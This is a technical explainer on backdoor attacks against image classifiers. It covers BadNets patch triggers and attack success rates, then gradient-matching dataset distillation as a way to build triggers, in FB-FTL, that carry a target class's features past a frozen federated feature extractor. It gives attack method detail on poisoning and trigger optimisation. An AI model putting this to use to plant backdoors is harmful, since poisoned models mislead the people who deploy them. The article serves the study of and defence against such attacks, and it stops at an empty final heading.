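# Backdoor triggers made by dataset distillation from the features of a target class

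## Background: backdoors, patch triggers and frozen feature extractors

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when an input contains a particular change, called the trigger. The model works normally on every other input, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. In image classification, the trigger is usually a small arbitrary pattern, such as a coloured square, that has no connection with any class until training creates one. In *Let's focus*, Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2026) instead built a trigger using dataset distillation, a technique for compressing a large training set into a handful of synthetic images. The trigger's pixels carry a condensed form of the features of whichever class the attacker wants the model to predict. They chose this kind of trigger because, they argued, an ordinary square would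 not work in the training arrangement they were attacking.

### A stop sign with a yellow square

The standard example of a backdoor is the traffic-sign detector in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers used a dataset of 8,612 images of American stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, changed the label to "speed limit" and added the copies to the training data. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

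Speed limit is the target class here, the class that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. The figure of 90.3% is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[F(\hat{x}_i)=y_t\right]$$

where $F$ is the backdoored model, $\hat{x}_1,\dots,\hat{x}_N$ are test images with the trigger added, and $y_t$ is the target class. A careful test leaves out images that belonged to the target class from the start, since those would count as successes without any attack.

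Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. It has to stay close to that of an honestly trained model, or the victim will reject the network. In the traffic-sign case it was 89.3% on average, against 90.0% for the honest network. (The average hides some movement: accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose.)

The remaining quantity is the poisoning rate, the share of training samples the attacker alters. A higher rate makes the backdoor easier to plant but also easier to notice. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and his co-authors found that a backdoor could be planted with triggered images making up 10% of the training data. Later work uses much lower rates. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic comparison of 11,120 backdoored models, kept the rate between 0.5% and 2%. It found that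 the size of the patch mattered more than the rate. With 1% of the training images poisoned, widening a square from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised one network's ASR from 40% to more than 90%.

### Why an arbitrary patch works

Pasting a trigger $t$ onto an image $x$ takes a mask $m$, which equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere:

$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1-m) + t \odot m$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For a patch trigger, $t$ and $m$ are the same for every image. Training then minimises the usual classification loss over the clean and altered images together.

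The altered images differ from ordinary stop signs only by the square, and the clean stop signs in the training set are still labelled "stop", so the square is the only feature that reliably separates the two groups. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors, therefore strengthens whatever combination of filters responds to the square. This forms a new detector, which training connects to the speed-limit output strongly enough to outweigh the evidence for a stop sign. The pattern's subject hardly matters as long as the network can detect it. Small pictures of a bomb and a flower gave success rates of 94.2% and 93.7%.

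Gu and colleagues found such detectors in both networks. In the digit classifier, some first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters in its first layer. They attribute this partly to signs appearing at many sizes and angles, so the network may build its detector over several layers. Its last convolutional layer did contain three groups of neurons that activated only when the trigger was present.

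### Feature extractor and head

That location matters because engineers often train the two parts of a classifier separately. The early layers, the feature extractor $g$, turn an image into a list of numbers that describe its edges, textures and shapes. The last layers, the head $h$, turn those numbers into a class, so the whole classifier is $F(x) = h(g(x))$. In transfer learning, a developer takes an extractor that somebody else trained on a large dataset and trains only a new head for their own task, which needs much less data and computing time.

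An attacker who supplies the extractor can hide a trigger detector inside it. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored American network, kept its convolutional layers and retrained the fully connected layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The resulting network reached 74.9% accuracy on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, whereas a counterpart without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points when the trigger appeared. The neurons that respond to the trigger had survived the retraining, and multiplying their input weights by 20 lowered accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs and by about 6.6 points on clean ones. This is good evidence that those neurons caused the errors.

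Later attacks on published extractors are more elaborate. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) poisons a vision encoder and then suppresses the backdoor before release. The aim is for the victim's own fine-tuning to activate it. All such attacks require control over the extractor's training, which an attacker does not always have.

### Federated transfer learning

Federated learning lets several parties, called clients, train one model without sharing their data. In each round, the clients download the current model from a central server, train it on their own data and upload the new weights. The server then aggregates these weights into the next version of the model. Hospitals and banks are the usual examples of clients because neither can freely share records.

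Federated transfer learning (FTL) adds a pre-trained feature extractor to federated learning. The scheme that Arazzi and colleagues attack follows *FedHealth* (2019), which recognises physical activity from wearable devices. Its network has two convolutional layers, two pooling layers and two fully connected layers. The server first trains a model on public data. The convolutional and pooling layers then stay frozen, meaning they no longer change, on the assumption that they detect low-level features useful to every user. The fully connected layers adapt to each user.

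| Component | Who determines it | Can a client see it? | Can a client change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Server | Yes | No |
| Feature extractor | Server, by training on the public data | Yes, including its internal activations | No |
| Head | All clients jointly, through the server | Yes, including its gradients | Partly, through its own update |
| A client's private data | That client | Yes | Yes |
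| Other clients' private data | Those clients | No | No |

Each client trains the head on a sum of two losses. One is ordinary classification error on its private images. The other, called CORAL (correlation alignment), penalises differences between the statistics of public and private features:

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T\rVert_F^2$$

Here $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of the features for the public and the private data, $d$ is the number of features, and the double bars denote the sum of squared entries. The term personalises the head to the client's data without changing the extractor.

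A malicious client can put triggers and false labels into its own data, and it influences the other clients through the head. Arazzi and colleagues define the poisoning rate per malicious client, so a rate of 1% means 1% of that client's images and a much smaller share of all the clients' images combined. The client can fully see the extractor and the data behind it, which helps the attacker. Arazzi and colleagues call this a worst case. Running the extractor on the server or in protected hardware would expose less, but they leave that case to future work.

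### What a frozen extractor prevents

The malicious client cannot create a filter for a yellow square, as happened in the traffic-sign network, because gradient descent on its poisoned images changes only the head. The head can use only the features learned in pre-training to distinguish the public classes. Arazzi and colleagues therefore expected the frozen layers to discard a patch. Patches did fail in their tests, although in their standard set-up nine clean clients also diluted the one poisoned update.

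Outside federated learning, Abad and colleagues froze all of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, except its last layer, and found that square patches had an ASR of nearly 0%. They then unfroze more layers one by one, and the backdoor began to work only once all the fully connected layers could train. They describe this step inconsistently, keeping all the convolutional layers frozen in one passage but referring to an unfrozen extractor in others. Even then, the ASR stayed low in most settings. They suspect that AlexNet's dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training, contributed, but say they are not sure. If retraining the fully connected layers was enough, frozen convolutions cannot fully explain the earlier failure.

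Three other networks in the same study, ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, did learn patch triggers with their convolutional filters frozen. But Abad and colleagues left the batch-normalisation layers trainable. These layers rescale and shift the signals between convolutions, so the feature extractors could still adapt a little. These results therefore do not show whether a completely frozen extractor would learn the triggers.

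*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) reports the opposite result from a cleaner test. The experiment also froze every layer of AlexNet except the last, and trained that layer to distinguish two categories of photograph. As a baseline for the paper's own method, it used false labels and a visible patch, 30 pixels square on a 224 by 224 image, at random positions. Accuracy on patched photographs of the source category fell to 42.4% with 100 poisoned training images and to 22.3% with 400. Since there were only two classes, every error was a prediction of the target class, so the attack success rates (ASR) were 57.6% and 77.7%.

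The conditions favoured the attacker. The 400 poisoned images made up a fifth of the training set, whereas Abad and colleagues never exceeded 2%; the patch was wider in proportion to the image; and it is easier to change a choice between two classes than a choice among ten. Still, the experiment shows that a patch backdoor can work with a frozen extractor. A patched image produces different features from a clean one, and a head can learn to use the difference if it is large enough and there are enough poisoned examples. However, training can no longer teach the extractor to detect the patch and so make the difference larger.

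The obstacle is therefore one of degree, and it weighs most on an attacker with a small share of the data. Such an attacker does better with a trigger to which the extractor already responds strongly, and best of all with one that produces features the head already associates with the target class. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) contains the limiting case. Each layer receives only what the layer before it passes on. If a triggered image $\hat{x}$ and a genuine image $x_t$ of the target class give exactly the same features, then

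$$g(\hat{x}) = g(x_t) \;\Rightarrow\; h(g(\hat{x})) = h(g(x_t))$$

for every possible head $h$. As *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* puts the point, the misclassification follows whatever the weights of the later layers. No amount of retraining the head on clean data would separate the two images. (In that extreme case the attacker would not need to poison anything either.) A real trigger covers only part of an image and matches the target's features only roughly, so poisoning has work left to do, but the freezing that hampers an arbitrary patch keeps such a trigger's features stable.

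### Dataset distillation, and what it is not

To make such a trigger, the attacker needs a compact version of what distinguishes the target class, which dataset distillation can compute. Dataset distillation, or dataset condensation, aims to learn a few synthetic samples on which a model trains almost as well as on the full dataset. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (Liu and Du, 2025) credits the idea to Wang and colleagues, who reduced the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to 100 synthetic images, ten per class. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that a standard network trained on those 100 images reached a test accuracy of 0.646, against 0.848 with the full set. Rather than selecting existing photographs, the procedure treats the pixels of the synthetic images as adjustable numbers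 and optimises them. In the variant called gradient matching, it does so until synthetic and real images produce nearly the same training gradients.

This requires only public images of the target class and the pre-trained model, both of which an FTL client has. Arazzi and colleagues' attack, FB-FTL (for "focused backdoor"), creates its trigger by using gradient matching to optimise a region of pixels inside an image of another class.

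Liu, Li and colleagues also combine distillation with backdoors, but their attacker is a company that distils datasets for customers. The company inserts a trigger, which can be as arbitrary as a white square, into the data before or during distillation. A customer who trains on the small synthetic dataset then gets a backdoored model. In FB-FTL, the attacker runs distillation privately, before federated training starts, to make the trigger itself, and nobody receives a distilled dataset.

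Neither attack involves knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. Knowledge distillation produces a model, whereas dataset distillation produces data, and Liu and colleagues treat the two techniques as independent. The names are easy to confuse, and Arazzi and colleagues write "knowledge distillation" at one point when discussing their experiments on text, though their method trains no student.

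## How gradient matching condenses a class

In training, an image changes a network only through its gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Two sets of images that produced the same gradients at every step would train identical networks, even if the images looked nothing alike. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen based gradient matching on this fact in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching* (2020).

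### The objective

The procedure needs a network, a pool of real images of one class, and synthetic images of that class, which start as random noise. The label of a synthetic image stays fixed and only its pixels change. One update has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of real images of the class. Zhao and colleagues used 256, and found that the number mattered little above 64.
2. Run the real batch and the synthetic images through the same network and compute the average cross-entropy loss of each group. (Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.)
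3. Differentiate both losses with respect to the weights, which gives two gradients, and measure the distance $D$ between them.
4. Differentiate $D$ with respect to the synthetic pixels and move the pixels a small step in the direction that reduces it. The weights stay where they are.

Over a whole run, the objective is

$$\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{syn}}(\theta_t),\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{real}}(\theta_t)\big)\right]$$

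where $S$ is the set of synthetic images, $\theta_t$ the network's weights after $t$ rounds of training, and the expectation averages over random starting weights $\theta_0$.

The fourth step requires second derivatives because $D$ already contains a gradient. Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks*, point out that the method is therefore not strictly well defined for networks with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero and has a kink at zero. Their main proofs use a smoother function instead. In practice the kink seems harmless. On handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues trained a ReLU classifier to 91.7% accuracy on images condensed with a ReLU network, and to 91.2% on images condensed with a smooth sigmoid network.

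For $D$ they use the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and unaffected by their lengths. They group the weights by the output node they feed, take one cosine per node, and add up the shortfalls:

$$d(A,B)=\sum_{i}\left(1-\frac{A_i\cdot B_i}{\lVert A_i\rVert\,\lVert B_i\rVert}\right)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two gradients for one layer, $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the parts belonging to node $i$, and $D$ is the sum of $d$ over the layers. Grouping by node matters more in some networks than in others. With one synthetic image per digit, a ResNet reached 89.4% accuracy using the grouped cosine, against 68.8% using a single cosine over the whole gradient and 68.0% using the squared Euclidean distance. On a small convolutional network, the Euclidean distance did slightly better than the grouped cosine, 92.7% to 91.7%.

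### Why there are so many networks

Zhao and colleagues first aimed to make a network trained on the synthetic images finish with the same weights as one trained on the real images. Matching only the final weights is hard, because the two sets of weights can lie far apart with many local minima between them. They therefore required the weights to match at every training step. In preliminary runs, the two networks stayed so close that they could use one network in place of both and compare only the gradients.

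The loss sums over $t$ because a gradient depends on the network's weights, and images matched only at the random starting weights might guide training poorly once the weights have changed. After each round of pixel updates, the procedure trains the network briefly on the synthetic images and then matches gradients again at the new weights. For ten images per class, Zhao and colleagues used ten rounds with 50 weight updates after each. For one image per class they used a single round, so the procedure never trains the network.

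The outermost loop restarts with new random weights up to 1,000 times. The dataset was meant to train new networks, and images fitted to only one network could depend on its peculiarities. An attacker who knows the victim's frozen extractor has less need for this generality, so FB-FTL uses only that network.

Within each round, the procedure handles each class separately. Zhao and colleagues say they do this because it saves memory and because the average gradient of one class is easier to imitate than that of a mixture. Handling classes separately also lets an attacker condense only the target class.

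The weak point is the practice of training the network on its own synthetic images. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization*, found that the network soon overfits so small a set. The synthetic gradients then shrink towards zero while the real ones grow. Training the network on real data instead raised accuracy from 60.6% to 63.4% with 50 images per class on CIFAR-10, and to 67.0% once they also replaced the cosine with a squared distance. (With the overfitted networks, the squared distance had managed only 25.8%.)

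Kim and colleagues also found that gradient matching works best with networks trained for about ten epochs. At that stage, images of the same class produce gradients in similar directions, but the directions diverge later. A server's finished feature extractor has been trained well past that stage. However, the study measured how well the condensed images train a new classifier, not how well they work as triggers, so it is unknown how much the extra training would hinder an attacker.

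### Other ways to distil a dataset

Meta-model matching, also known as performance matching, is the original approach of Wang and colleagues. It optimises the final result directly:

$$\min_S\; L_{\text{real}}\big(\theta^{S}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^{S}=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{syn}}(\theta)$$

Wang's method trains a network on the synthetic images, tests it on the real ones, and changes the pixels to lower the test loss. Each pixel update has to pass back through the whole training run, which takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, Zhao and colleagues report that this method took 214 minutes and reached 36.8% accuracy, while gradient matching took 105 minutes, used less than half the memory, and reached 39.1%. Their 36.8%, measured on a customised AlexNet, is far below the 64.6% that *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* reports, so the network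 and settings matter when comparing results for distilled images.

Distribution matching, which Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, introduced, leaves out the loss and compares features:

$$\min_S\; \text{MMD}\big[\psi(S),\,\psi(R)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the set of real images of the class, and $\psi$ gives the features in a network's second-to-last layer. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between two collections of points. In its simplest form, it is the distance between their averages. Matching features this way takes little compute because it needs no second derivatives and no training, but Liu and Du conclude that it often yields less accurate classifiers than gradient matching on large datasets.

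Trajectory matching compares longer stretches of training. In the notation of Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, it minimises

$$\frac{\lVert \hat\theta_{t+N}-\theta^*_{t+M}\rVert^2}{\lVert \theta^*_{t}-\theta^*_{t+M}\rVert^2}$$

where $\theta^*$ are weights recorded during training on real data, and $\hat\theta_{t+N}$ are the weights reached from $\theta^*_t$ after $N$ steps on synthetic data. A value of 0 means that $N$ synthetic steps did the work of $M$ real ones, and a value of 1 is what a network would score by not moving. The method captures effects that build up over many steps, at the price of recording full training runs and tuning the lengths $N$ and $M$.

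Meta-model and trajectory matching use their extra computation to reproduce a long training run. That is unnecessary for a trigger, because nobody will train a classifier from scratch on it. Distribution matching is a stronger alternative to gradient matching, since an attacker facing a frozen extractor wants the right features and could match them directly. How much gradient matching adds over distribution matching depends on what information a gradient contains.

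### What is in the gradient

Take the last layer of a classifier, a matrix $W$ that turns a feature vector $h$ into one score per class. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p$. Let $e_t$ be the one-hot target, a vector with 1 in the position of the target class and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is $p-e_t$, the error vector, and since the scores are $Wh$, the chain rule gives

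$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W}=(p-e_t)\,h^\top$$

Each entry of this matrix is one component of the error multiplied by one feature. For a second image with probabilities $p'$ and features $h'$, the same multiplication carries over to the cosine between the two gradients:

$$\cos(G,G')=\cos(p-e_t,\;p'-e_t)\times\cos(h,\,h')$$

The similarity between two gradients is therefore the similarity between their errors multiplied by the similarity between their features. This holds when each gradient is computed from one image, for the weights of a single linear layer, excluding the bias.

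The two factors have very different ranges. Both images carry the target label, even if one of them is a picture of something else with a trigger on it. Both error vectors are therefore negative at the target class and positive or zero everywhere else. Write $q$ for the way an image's remaining probability divides among the other classes. The error vector is then $(1-p_t)(q-e_t)$, and the cosine becomes

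$$\frac{1+q\cdot q'}{\sqrt{(1+\lVert q\rVert^2)(1+\lVert q'\rVert^2)}}$$

The numerator is at least 1 and the denominator is at most 2, so the error cosine is never below one half. With only two classes, it is always 1. The feature cosine can be anything from 0 to 1 when features are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU.

### A worked example

Suppose there are three classes and three features, and the target is class 3. An image of class 1 with an unfinished trigger on it has probabilities $p=(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1)$ and features $h=(3,\,1,\,0)$. A real image of class 3 has $p'=(0.05,\,0.05,\,0.9)$ and $h'=(0,\,1,\,3)$.

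Subtracting the target from each gives error vectors of $(0.7,\,0.2,\,-0.9)$ and $(0.05,\,0.05,\,-0.1)$. Their dot product is 0.135 and their lengths are about 1.158 and 0.122, so the cosine is

$$\frac{0.135}{1.158\times 0.122}\approx 0.95$$

The features have a dot product of 1 and both have length $\sqrt{10}$, so their cosine is 0.10. The gradients therefore also have a cosine of about 0.10, although the network classifies one image as class 1 and the other as class 3.

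Now suppose that the optimiser changes the trigger's pixels so that the features become $(1,\,1,\,2)$, and hold the errors fixed to isolate the effect:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the triggered image | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 2) |
| Error cosine | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Feature cosine | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.10 | 0.86 |

Had the optimiser instead made the two error vectors identical and left the features alone, the gradient cosine would have gone from 0.095 to 0.100. Nearly all the pressure falls on the features. (In a real network the errors would move as well, because the probabilities depend on the features, but their cosine would stay between one half and 1.)

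The table uses one cosine for the whole matrix. With the node-by-node distance of Zhao and colleagues, the errors do not affect the result. The gradient for node $i$ is the feature vector multiplied by a single number, which has the same sign for both images, so every node's cosine equals the feature cosine. The distance in the example falls from $3\times(1-0.10)=2.70$ to $3\times(1-0.90)$, or about 0.29.

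The claim that gradient matching copies features depends on using a cosine rather than squared Euclidean distance. The triggered image's gradient is more than nine times as long as the real one's, because the network gives class 3 a probability of only 0.1 on the triggered image and 0.9 on the real one. The squared distance between the gradients starts at about 13.3. Giving the triggered image the same errors as the real one, without changing its features, would reduce the distance to 0.27. An optimiser could therefore remove most of the distance by raising the probability of class 3 in any way the head's weights allow, and the result need not resemble class 3 in any other respect.

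### From one image to a batch

Matching the head's gradient alone is enough to condense a dataset when the extractor is good. In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025) froze large pre-trained extractors, put a random linear head on top and optimised one synthetic image per class with a single cosine over the head's gradient. They used ImageNet-1k, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With the DINO-v2 extractor, a new head trained on the synthetic images reached 75.0% accuracy, against 83.0% for a head trained on every photograph and 69.5% for one trained on the single photograph per class whose features lay closest to the class average. This setup is close to that of an FTL client, although the extractors in FTL experiments are far smaller.

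With a batch of $B$ real images, the head's gradient is an average,

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}(p_i-e_t)\,h_i^\top$$

and it no longer separates neatly into errors and features. Each image's features enter in proportion to its error. An image of class 3 with probabilities $(0.25,\,0.25,\,0.5)$ has an error vector five times as long as the one with $(0.05,\,0.05,\,0.9)$, and so counts five times as much. A trained head therefore tilts the target towards images of the class that it classifies with less confidence.

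A random head with very small weights has no such tilt. It gives every class a probability of about $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, so all images of one class have nearly the same error vector. The factorisation then returns, with the average features of the class in place of $h$. Xia, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching*, worked out the corresponding result for a batch that contains all classes in equal numbers. The gradient for the weights $W_c$ of class $c$ becomes

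$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_c}\approx\frac{C-1}{C^2}\left[\bar h_{\text{other}}-\bar h_{c}\right]^\top$$

where $\bar h_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ and $\bar h_{\text{other}}$ that of all the other classes together.

They tested the approximation by distilling with a new random head at every step, with one fixed random head, and with the formula alone. Across four extractors, the resulting accuracies differed by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is good evidence that a small random head contributes almost nothing beyond the averages. However, their head weights had a standard deviation of 0.01. Cazenavette and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1, which would push the probabilities further from $1/C$. A trained head departs even further from the conditions of the derivation.

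Under those conditions, gradient matching on one class comes close to distribution matching in its simplest form, since both move the synthetic features towards the class average. The cosine fixes only the direction of the features, while distribution matching also fixes their size. Like distribution matching, gradient matching on one class ignores how the target class differs from the others, because a single-class batch supplies only the average of the target class. A feature that every class shares counts as much as one that sets the target apart. *Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2022) found that combining matching within classes and matching between classes was more accurate than either alone in most cases across four datasets. A trigger optimised only on images of the target class could therefore use some of its few pixels for features that do not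 help override the original label.

### Convolutional layers

If the attacker also matches gradients in the earlier layers, a similar identity applies. A convolutional filter $w$ slides across the image and meets a patch of features $h_i$ at each position $i$. Kim and colleagues show that its gradient is

$$\frac{d\ell}{dw}=\sum_i a_i\,h_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{d\ell}{d(w^\top h_i)}$$

The factor $a_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to the filter's output at that position, so the gradient is a sum of local features weighted by this sensitivity.

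Kim and colleagues conjecture that gradient matching does better than plain feature matching because this weighting favours features that bear on the label. Their own comparison gives this mixed support. With 50 images per class on CIFAR-10, feature matching reached 65.6% accuracy and the existing form of gradient matching reached 60.6%. Only their improved version of gradient matching beat feature matching, at 69.5%, and it differed in several other ways.

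The sum over positions also discards location, so a pattern in one corner can produce the same filter gradients as an object in the middle of the frame. This suits a trigger confined to a small region. A fully connected head is more restrictive if it receives the feature map without pooling over the whole image, because each of its weights then applies to one position. To match the head's gradients, the trigger has to produce the target's features where the target's own images tend to have them.

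## Which features survive condensation

Each class of CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs, and gradient matching can reduce them to ten synthetic images or one. Most of what distinguishes one truck photograph from another must be lost, and a trigger made by the same procedure can carry only what remains. The evidence on what remains comes from distilled datasets rather than triggers, and some of it does not extend to gradient matching.

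### Ordinary networks recognise distilled images

Yang and colleagues compared four sets of 100 distilled CIFAR-10 images, ten per class. The sets came from gradient matching, distribution matching, trajectory matching and backpropagation through time (BPTT), a form of meta-model matching. For most experiments they trained a small network with three convolutional layers for 300 iterations, about one and a half passes through the CIFAR-10 photographs.

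They first reversed the usual test by training networks on real photographs and having them classify the distilled images. Networks of four different architectures classified the images well, which they could not have done if the images worked only by pushing the weights in a useful direction and contained nothing typical of their class. A ResNet-18's features for most of the images were also close to its features for real test photographs of the same class. The small network reached 100% accuracy on the images from BPTT and trajectory matching, and 70–80% on those from gradient and distribution matching, which retain less information.

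This reversed test is the relevant one for a trigger, because the victim's extractor learned from photographs and has to respond to distilled pixels as it would to the target class. Guessing among ten classes would succeed 10% of the time, so 70–80% is a strong response. But the test used whole images, whereas a trigger covers part of an image that also contains evidence for another class.

### What a network learns first

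The network's accuracy on the distilled images stopped improving after about iteration 150, while its accuracy on real test photographs continued to rise. Yang and colleagues conclude that distilled data holds the information that a network learns early in training.

A comparison of mistakes supports this. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can fail on different photographs, so agreement between their predictions gives some idea of whether they learned the same things. Yang and colleagues trained a model on each distilled set and compared its predictions with those of models of similar accuracy that had either trained on all the photographs but stopped early, or trained for 100 epochs on a random 0.5% to 5% of them. For all four distillation methods, the model trained on distilled images agreed more with the early-stopped models than with those trained on a random subset. The model trained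 on images from gradient matching had the same accuracy as a network stopped at iteration 35, before it had seen a fifth of the photographs. For BPTT, the corresponding point was iteration 130.

For their third piece of evidence, Yang and colleagues measured the curvature of a network's loss on each distilled set while the network trained on photographs. Curvature is how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. High curvature indicates that the distilled images could still change the network a great deal, and a flat region late in training indicates that they have little left to add. For BPTT and trajectory matching, the curvature rose to a peak and then flattened within the 300 iterations. For gradient and distribution matching, it fluctuated too much for them to draw a conclusion.

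To find out what the fluctuation meant in practice, Yang and colleagues took a network already trained on photographs for 300 iterations and trained it for another 300 on distilled images. Accuracy improved by less than 2% with BPTT and trajectory matching, but fell by 5–7% with gradient and distribution matching. Images from gradient matching therefore contain something besides early features, which Yang and colleagues suggest is noise irrelevant to the classification task. In a trigger, such noise would use up pixels without making the image look more like the target class to the network.

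Gradient matching may also partly explain why distilled data favors features learned early in training. The method, as Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen designed it, takes its gradients from networks that have just started training, so it produces images suited to such networks. An attacker in federated transfer learning would instead take gradients from a fully trained extractor, which has already learned its late features. A trigger made that way could include features that distilled datasets lack.

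A trigger's small size, by contrast, may limit it to the earliest features. When Yang and colleagues varied the number of images distilled with BPTT, the curvature peaked at around iteration 50 for one image per class and after iteration 100 for 50 images per class. Larger sets captured more of the later training. A trigger is at most one image, so it would capture little of the later training if gradient matching behaves like BPTT here.

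### What single images contain

Distilled images are hard to interpret by eye, so Yang and colleagues measured the effect of removing them. The influence of a distilled image $x_d$ on a test photograph $x_t$ is

$$I(x_d\to x_t)=L(x_t;\,\theta_{-d})-L(x_t;\,\theta)$$

where $\theta$ are the weights after training on all 100 distilled images, $\theta_{-d}$ are the weights after training on the other 99, and $L$ is the loss. A large positive value means that the network classifies the photograph much worse without that distilled image. The influences from two training runs with different random seeds correlated strongly, so the measure reflects the images rather than chance.

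LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words, then labelled the test photographs with attributes such as colour and surroundings. For some distilled images, the photographs they influenced most shared an attribute. Two car images from BPTT and one from trajectory matching mainly helped the network recognise yellow cars. Other BPTT images most influenced photographs of cars in parking lots, planes on runways, jets in the sky, birds against blue sky, and deer in grassy or snowy fields.

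These are selected examples, and Yang and colleagues compiled the attributes by hand after looking at the most influenced photographs. They show that a single distilled image can hold information more specific than its class, but not how often this happens. The yellow-car effect was clearest for BPTT and trajectory matching. Many of the attributes describe the object's surroundings. A network that has learned "deer" partly from grass can classify many photographs correctly, because deer often stand on grass.

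### Colour and background can crowd out shape

Two groups tested this directly in 2024 by adding a misleading cue to a dataset before distilling it. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation*, used handwritten digits in which 95% of the images of each digit had that digit's own colour, such as red for 0, and the other 5% had random colours. They tested the resulting classifiers on images whose colours were unrelated to the digit. A network trained on the full coloured dataset was only about 4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on randomly coloured digits. When they first distilled the data to ten images per digit, the same bias lowered accuracy by more than 50 points, whether they used gradient, distribution or trajectory matching.

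Lu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Dataset Bias on Dataset Distillation*, varied the strength of the bias and distilled each dataset to 50 images per digit. They tested gradient matching in its original form and in a later form, DSA, which applies the same kinds of random cropping, flipping and colour change to real and synthetic images before computing the gradients. The accuracies on unbiased digits were:

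| Training data | No colour bias | 80% of digits in their class's colour | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 99.5% | 98.5% | 95.2% |
| Gradient matching with DSA | 98.1% | 95.3% | 84.3% |
| Gradient matching, original form | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65.1% |
| Distribution matching | 97.4% | 74.2% | 12.9% |

All three methods lost more than ordinary training did, but the amount varied widely. At 95% bias, distribution matching kept almost nothing except colour, while DSA lost about 14 points. The number of images also matters, at least for gradient matching. In Cui and colleagues' own tests of DSA at 95% bias, accuracy on unbiased digits was 27.3% with ten images per digit and 68.5% with 50.

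Cui and colleagues offer two reasons for the amplification. The first is that ten images drawn from a set that is 95% biased may well all be biased. The chance of this is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and it falls to about 8% for 50 images. This fits the improvement of DSA with 50 images, but distribution matching improved only from 19.6% to 23.8%. The second reason, that distribution matching copies the average features of a class, explains that result better. When 95 of every 100 zeros are red, the average zero is red however many synthetic images the method produces.

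Colour also survives because it is easy for a network to learn and separates the classes well. A method that optimises synthetic images to train a good classifier will put colour into them early. This agrees with the finding that distilled images hold what networks learn first.

Gradient matching may be less affected by the bias because it weights each image in proportion to its error. A blue zero produces a large error in a network that has learned to associate zeros with red, so it gets more weight than a red one, whereas distribution matching weights them equally. Neither group tested this explanation, but it is consistent with the results in the table. The random colour changes in DSA probably also help by making colour a less reliable cue during distillation.

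Cui and colleagues also showed that the lost shape information could be condensed. They gave less weight to real images that had many close neighbours in a feature space that reflects the bias. This raised DSA's accuracy with ten images per digit from 27.3% to 91.9%. Correcting the problem after distillation worked less well. With 50 images per digit made by distribution matching, SelecMix, a training method meant to stop networks from relying on such shortcuts, raised accuracy only from 23.8% to 53.7%. Training on the full biased dataset gives more than 85%, so distillation had already removed much of the shape information.

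With a single image per digit, the case closest to a trigger, the same reweighting raised accuracy for DSA only from 25.9% to 32.6%. The gain may be small because a single image cannot show a digit in many colours, so a network trained on it cannot learn to ignore colour.

Distillation increased the damage from biased backgrounds, as it had with biased colours. Cui and colleagues pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs of places, so that most T-shirts, for instance, appeared in a bamboo forest. Reweighting raised DSA's accuracy with ten images per class from 52.8% to 66.4%.

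### Noise and blur mostly average out

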